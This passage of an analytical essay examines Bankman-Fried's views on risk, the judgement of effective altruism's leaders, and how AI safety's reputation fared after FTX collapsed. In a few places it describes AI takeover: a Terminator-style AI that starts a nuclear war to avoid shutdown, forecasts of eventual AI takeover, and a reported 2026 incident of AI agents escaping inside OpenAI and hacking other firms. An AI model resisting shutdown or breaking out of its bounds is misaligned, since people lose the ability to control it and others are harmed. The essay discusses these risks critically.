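The two options break even when other funders supply about $11.5 billion, and at $50 billion the gamble is clearly better. Wiblin estimated that a $15 billion foundation would multiply the resources of the fields Bankman-Fried cared about most by between two and five. That implies other funding of about $4 billion to $15 billion, a range that includes the break-even point. So on this illustration, he was right that one could make a theoretical case for either choice.

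Bankman-Fried had reasoned similarly in a December 2020 Twitter thread, which Haghani and White quote. He argued that even someone with logarithmic returns should be almost risk-neutral about thousands or millions of dollars when "the backdrop is trillions". The mathematics is correct, but the world's total spending is the wrong backdrop for a donor who mostly funds small fields that few other people support, especially when he is risking billions.

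A commenter called Misha, replying to Wiblin, thought altruists probably should take the 10% chance of $15 billion. By his very rough estimate, the certain $1 billion would be better only if an extra $15 billion made each further dollar at least three times less effective. He doubted that returns fell so fast, because Open Philanthropy's standard for global health grants had not changed drastically when its available funds changed a lot. He admitted longtermism was a harder case, but suggested a much richer movement could buy a big stake in the chipmaker TSMC, or that AI companies such as Anthropic might one day want tens of billions. Wiblin replied that a controlling stake in TSMC would tie up more than $200 billion, about 100 times what anyone had spent on targeted AI alignment work, and would have to be extremely valuable to justify that.

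Misha was right that the existence of diminishing returns settles very little by itself. His evidence about global health supports large bets by donors in that field, and Yglesias had already accepted such bets for smaller sums. The evidence is much weaker support for large bets by a donor like Bankman-Fried, whose main interests were elsewhere. It also doesn't answer the objection about stranded people or justify the Probability Fairy's bet, where the expected gain is only $4,000.

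### What Bankman-Fried believed about risk

Another commenter accused Yglesias of bad journalism for writing that Bankman-Fried thought someone with his wealth should be indifferent between keeping it and a 50:50 double-or-nothing bet. The commenter said that Bankman-Fried could not have held this view, and that the 80,000 Hours passage did not show that he did. A donor can prefer a 10% chance of $15 billion to a certain $1 billion and still be quite averse to risk, because the gamble is worth so much more on average.

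This is correct about the passage, and the last row of the table is an example. But Yglesias was reporting what Bankman-Fried had told him in person, and the interview is closer to that than the introduction is. Wiblin said staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried replied, "Completely agree." He said he had been trying to maximise "the linear amount that you make", and he described taking early risks that gave his business a significant chance of going bust.

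Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that the world could absorb at least $100 billion before donors risked running out of good things to do, and that he would be a little surprised if anyone could usefully spend $10 billion a year. Doubling a $20 billion fortune would have left him well under the $100 billion limit, so in his own view he had little reason to fear the bet. His mistake was to treat money as almost equally useful until good projects ran out. A donor with $40 billion can still find worthwhile projects, but they may be much worse than the ones a donor with $5 billion would fund.

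The Twitter thread suggests that Bankman-Fried was not quite risk-neutral. He imagined having $100,000 and being offered a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times his stake. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets that assumes logarithmic returns, gives a stake of about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000 because his own returns were "closer to linear". A risk-neutral person would have staked the full $100,000. Yglesias therefore slightly overstated Bankman-Fried's view if he meant his description to cover every bet, but he was right about its general direction.

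In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried checked that the two Earths would not affect each other and wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real, but then accepted the hypothetical. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, but the chance that anything survives ten rounds is about one in 840. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in humanity's destruction, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

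This answer is about welfare, not dollars. Someone can be risk-neutral about how much good happens in the world but careful with money, because money has diminishing returns. So the exchange does not prove that Bankman-Fried would have accepted the Fairy's bet, though it shows that a high chance of total ruin did not deter him. The trial judge, Kaplan, took the answer seriously. At sentencing, he described Bankman-Fried as a man "willing to flip a coin" over whether life on Earth continued, as quoted in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024).

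### The judgement of EA's leaders

Yglesias did not know how much Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk had contributed to FTX's collapse. He thought Bankman-Fried showed poor judgement by arguing so forcefully for such risks, and that it was worse that others repeated the argument as "sound EA doctrine".

Wiblin replied in the thread that he had never believed in risk neutrality about dollars, which he called "severely misguided". He said that by "totally rational" he had meant thinking in terms of expected value in general, and that colleagues rarely checked the posts accompanying episodes. He had wanted to persuade ordinary listeners to be more ambitious, and he argued that more than 99.9% of them would never handle billions and that anyone who did would have advisers to warn them. But the guest was a billionaire describing how he ran his companies. A pseudonymous commenter asked what else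 80,000 Hours had published for the sake of simplicity that its staff considered "severely misguided". The question was fair, because in a 2020 survey just over half of effective altruists had named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved.

Yglesias still offers little evidence for judging the leaders as a group. He quoted one organisation's podcast notes, and their author disowned them within weeks. 80,000 Hours (2022) also recorded a new introduction to the episode on 1 December and linked to Wiblin's clarifications. The episode most clearly shows a failure to challenge an important donor. One person in the thread remembered noticing while listening that such a level of risk made no sense, but telling no one. Another thought Wiblin should have asked whether listeners ought to expect FTX to go bankrupt.

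Answering that question required no inside information, so Yglesias gave more weight to the endorsement than to how much the leaders knew about FTX. His criticism would stand even without the fraud. If Bankman-Fried had run an honest exchange and lost his own fortune on a legal bet at slightly favourable odds, the customers would have kept their deposits, but the people who had built their work around his grants would still have lost their funding.

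## Whether the case for AI safety survived the scandal

Some of the people whose judgement Yglesias now doubted were also warning that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. Effective altruists had helped to shape and fund AI safety, research and policy work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Yet Yglesias discussed AI in only one item of his November Slow Boring essay, a speculative sixth claim that called for regulation and more responsible research. He thought most AI research was controlled by companies mainly interested in selling advertising and Chinese firms trying to entrench a tyrannical regime.

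Yglesias made no separate argument about whether the scandal should make people trust AI safety less. But he had written about AI several times that year, and those essays contain most of an answer.

### Yglesias on AI before the collapse

In April 2022, in *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias defended a comparison that many safety researchers dislike because they worry that people will picture an android with a shotgun. He thought Skynet, the computer system that runs the American military's defences in the *Terminator* films, was a decent introduction to the alignment problem, which he described as how to design a superintelligent machine without accidentally unleashing a catastrophe. In one version of the story, Skynet decides that all people are threats. In another, its operators are alarmed by how fast it is learning and try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war because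 it can't achieve its goals if it is shut down.

He also thought the films portrayed the politics accurately. Blowing up one laboratory does not stop rival militaries from building the same thing, and an American ban on such research would be "unilateral disarmament". The only solution he saw was to work out how to build a safe superintelligent system.

That left Yglesias, as a policy columnist, with little to recommend. In his May essay in Slow Boring, he wrote that he wavered over rogue AI partly because he didn't know what sharing the worry "actually commits you to in practice".

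Yglesias wrote more concretely about AI risk in September, in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (2022). He observed that some AI labs believed their research was more dangerous than work on nuclear weapons, yet did not even keep it on computers cut off from the internet. He blamed competition, because a careful lab would lose the race to a careless one. Governments normally solve this problem by imposing the same rule on everyone, but an American rule would not bind China.

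To get around this, he suggested using ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Governments could let ASML sell only to chipmakers that accepted safety rules, such as a remote shutoff or a limit on how many chips can run together. He also wanted antitrust officials to promise not to punish labs for agreeing on a safety code. After several days talking to people at an EA conference, he admitted that nobody had a compelling plan for what the rules should be.

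Yglesias argued that these ideas were reasonable whatever the exact risk, because they would cost little more than some lost business for ASML and slightly more expensive AI. This is plausible for a remote shutoff. But a limit strict enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous system would probably hold back useful ones too, so the case for it depends heavily on how likely the danger is.

In his September essay, Yglesias singled out OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as labs whose founders shared the worry about AI. In November he described advertising companies and Chinese firms but left out OpenAI and Anthropic. FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic that spring, so he omitted the company that linked Bankman-Fried's money most directly to AI.

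### Whether fear of AI depends on longtermism

In August 2022, Yglesias had argued in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that the worry about AI does not rest on longtermism. His doubts about that philosophy therefore did not have to extend to AI safety.

Yglesias began with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a nuclear war that kills 99.9 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second was far worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have an enormous number of descendants. Most people think the two are about equally bad.

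This reasoning can lead to strange conclusions. Yglesias imagined a 0.001 percent chance that climate change wipes out humanity, which somebody could cut to 0.0001 percent by killing half of all people, or about 4 billion. The risk would fall by nine in a million. On a simple count of lives, the killing would be worth it if extinction would prevent more than about 440 trillion future lives. Some longtermists expect the future to hold more than that, but most people would still refuse to do it.

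People worried about AI were not asking anyone to accept a trade like this. Yglesias cited Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had predicted in 2020 that AI would transform the world by about 2050 and had since moved her median date to 2040. She thought that without specific countermeasures, current research would likely lead to an AI takeover eventually. Yglesias wrote that if she was right, this mattered to anyone who cared about their family or town, whatever they thought about people in the distant future.

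Yglesias compared AI safety advocates to a charity worker on a bed net programme who discovers a new malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. The worker would need to convince people that the parasite was real, not that they should give to bed nets. Likewise, Yglesias thought that the dispute over AI was about "a contentious empirical claim", and that wanting to prevent extinction required no unusual ethics.

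Others had separated the two questions before him. *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, an EA Forum post, pointed out that even the FTX Future Fund's typical pandemic project aimed to prevent outbreaks in the next 10 to 30 years. *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, rejected the philosophy but fully agreed that society should act on near-term risks.

Much criticism of longtermism therefore does not address the worry about AI. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill as writing that we can often ignore an action's effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and objects that climate change will do serious harm in that period. This is a good objection to strong longtermism, which makes the far future the overriding priority, but it does not answer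 someone who fears dying in an AI takeover in 2040. Replying to the EA Forum post, MacAskill said he preferred to promote a weaker longtermism because he was more confident in it and it usually led to the same actions in practice.

Yglesias's essay annoyed one EA Forum commenter, who found it through his piece on FTX. The commenter gave a substantial share of their earnings to people working on AI risk, and said they did so more to let future generations exist than to save themselves and everyone they knew. Another commenter replied that anyone who accepts the strange factual beliefs about AI will want to prevent extinction without needing any moral philosophy. Both were right, because the first commenter was explaining why they gave, while the second was describing what the argument for preventing extinction requires. Yglesias overreached when he wrote that people in the field did not seem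 to be moved by "any particularly unusual ideas about the long term", but his argument holds regardless of their motives.

The near-term case for AI safety does not settle what people may do to prevent the danger, since a person could use a near-term emergency to excuse fraud just as easily as a distant one. In *Longtermists are perceived as power seeking*, another EA Forum discussion, one participant warned that dropping longtermism could make the case for AI safety more dangerous. Most people would laugh at a call for extreme measures to fill the galaxy with happy beings, the participant argued, but they might listen to someone who said "extreme measures are needed or we might all die".

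Eli Lifland examined the arguments for himself and concluded that putting existential risk ahead of other causes does require counting future people. Yglesias replied that this kind of ranking is "a little bit fake". He wrote five columns a week and had few useful things to say about AI, so taking the risk seriously did not stop him from giving to global health.

That answer is fair for a columnist, but a foundation has to decide how to spend each dollar. At GiveWell's rough figure of $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on the best health programmes saves about 200,000 people. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, $1 billion of AI safety work would match that if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. That seems achievable if Cotra was right about the danger, but it is much harder to believe if the danger is remote. The case for spending the money on AI may then depend on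 counting future people after all.

### Trusting the people who give the warning

Yglesias did not apply his August argument to FTX, but it implies that if the danger from AI is a question of fact, neither Bankman-Fried's crimes nor a flaw in longtermism reduces it.

The weak point is how outsiders learn the facts. In 2022 nobody could examine an AI takeover the way any competent laboratory could examine the parasite. Yglesias's main evidence came from Cotra, who worked inside the movement. He explained in a footnote that her job existed because Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy had expanded from charity research into existential risk. Three months later he gave readers a reason to doubt the movement's judgement by pointing out that 80,000 Hours had endorsed reasoning about risk that Robert Wiblin disowned in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*.

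Although judging a donor's bets is different from judging AI, both involve weighing probabilities against enormous stakes. The mistake about Bankman-Fried went uncorrected because people who noticed it kept quiet, and similar mistakes could survive in AI forecasting if the forecasters, their employers and their funders all belong to the same circle. That is a good reason to give less weight to agreement among effective altruists and see what others think.

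Concern about AI extends beyond effective altruism. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case made by MIRI, a research institute that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. It cites a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists, none of whom made his name in effective altruism. Hinton has said that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable figure, but also that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. These figures are so far apart that they should be treated as rough personal judgements, not measurements.

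*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues against deferring even to AI researchers. It cites Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting to argue that experts consistently overestimate the risks from their own field, and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. This is a reason to distrust both of Hinton's numbers, but not to put the risk near zero, since a confident prediction that AI will be safe is also a long-range forecast.

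Experts may also disagree because they have different dangers in mind. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly dismiss the whole risk for that reason. He thinks the more basic danger is that such systems will confer power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. So a reader who doubts that a superintelligence would go rogue, and distrusts the people who believe it would, could still worry about how humans would use one.

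By 2026 the public could also judge AI risk from events. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hacking is far less serious than extinction, and these writers have argued for years that AI will kill everyone. But people no longer have to rely on forecasters paid by effective altruists to see AI systems acting against their makers' wishes.

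### What happened to AI safety's reputation

AI safety lost a major donor when FTX collapsed and the Future Fund's grants stopped. The field kept its oldest large backer, Open Philanthropy. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Open Philanthropy had reportedly given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic had already received FTX's investment, and in 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay FTX's creditors.

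The scandal hurt the movement's name more than the case for AI safety. Scribner reports that Bankman-Fried's conviction damaged EA's reputation. In September 2026, the Trump administration responded to several AI leaders' calls for slower development by attacking EA by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said that EA-linked organisations belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for regulation that would handicap the United States.

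Bankman-Fried was useful to the critics. That week the conservative site HotAir published Strom (2026), *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. The financial claim is exaggerated but has a real basis in the $500 million. The spiritual claim is weaker. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run the company, has identified as an effective altruist.

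The administration had reasons to oppose AI safety that were unrelated to FTX. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that it feared losing ground to China and thought a slowdown might sink the stock market. She describes the attacks on EA as an attempt to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The attempt does not seem to have worked, because hostility to AI appears to have grown since the campaign began. In a recent Politico poll, 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

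The poll does not show whether Americans trust safety researchers or have heard of effective altruism. Many may have got the idea from *The Terminator*. But the poll is hard to reconcile with the fear that Bankman-Fried had made the whole subject disreputable. Yudkowsky and his co-authors report that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* won praise from both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and that a congressman held it up in the House. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, even Pinker (2026), a critic of the gloomiest predictions, distinguishes AI safety from "AI doom".

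Election spending is another test of whether the case for AI safety survived. Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign mostly kept quiet about EA, but by 2026 AI safety groups were spending openly and heavily on political races, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Their main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others who wanted to discourage regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while the pro-safety committees had become a major source of political money.

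Critics can fairly object to wealthy donors buying influence over AI policy, as they could when Bankman-Fried did it, but the objection applies to both sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups, and compares their methods to those of the cryptocurrency industry. The donors it names include both Anthropic and OpenAI, so safety money cannot be cleanly separated from industry money.

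AI safety gained public support and political money while "effective altruism" became an insult in Washington. It might have gained more without the FTX collapse, but AI changed so much after 2022 that nobody can isolate the scandal's effect.

### Yglesias's later view

Yglesias continued to treat AI risk as a factual dispute. In *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), he rejected the usual division between "doomers" and optimists. He wrote that few people with safety concerns say humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". Most of the supposed optimists, he argued, do not believe superintelligence is coming and debate AI as they would crypto or social media. He also called for thinking "beyond boosters and doomers" in the subtitle of *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*.

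By February 2026, Yglesias was complaining in *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block* that almost every medium-term policy question turned into an argument about where AI was heading. In *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) agreed that AI would matter more than Bitcoin and had more genuine technologists behind it, but he thought the mood was the same as it had been around Bitcoin and saw no evidence that AI was about to overturn society. This is the kind of doubt Yglesias asks for, because it concerns what AI can do rather than who pays the people worried about it.

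That September, in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), Yglesias wrote that the worriers, whom he now called "safetyists", believe that AI will accelerate in a way that transforms the world and that this has a nontrivial chance of causing human extinction. His summary of their case mentions neither EA nor FTX. The first belief explains why their investment advice to him had mostly been optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

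Four days later, in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias discussed Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee who had resigned because he thought AI capable of improving itself might lead to human extinction. Yglesias had barely noticed the news, since he had been talking to people with such views for years. But he came to think the resignation mattered because most people assume that nobody who really believed AI was so dangerous would help to build it. They suspect the warnings are marketing or a ploy for favourable regulation. By resigning, Coxon did what they would expect a believer to do. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a weekly AI roundup, said that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon turned this into an "avalanche".

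Yglesias had reasoned similarly in May 2022, when he took the salary Bankman-Fried gave away as a sign of sincerity. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show whether he is right.

Yglesias also defended the early worriers by noting that they had shown great foresight about technology and business and had "become very rich". By his own account of their position, their wealth shows only that they were right about the first step. Someone who bought Nvidia shares in time has no special authority on whether AI will kill us. The argument is also odd coming from Yglesias in particular, because it would have supported trusting Bankman-Fried in the spring of 2022, when he too was an eccentric who had become very rich.
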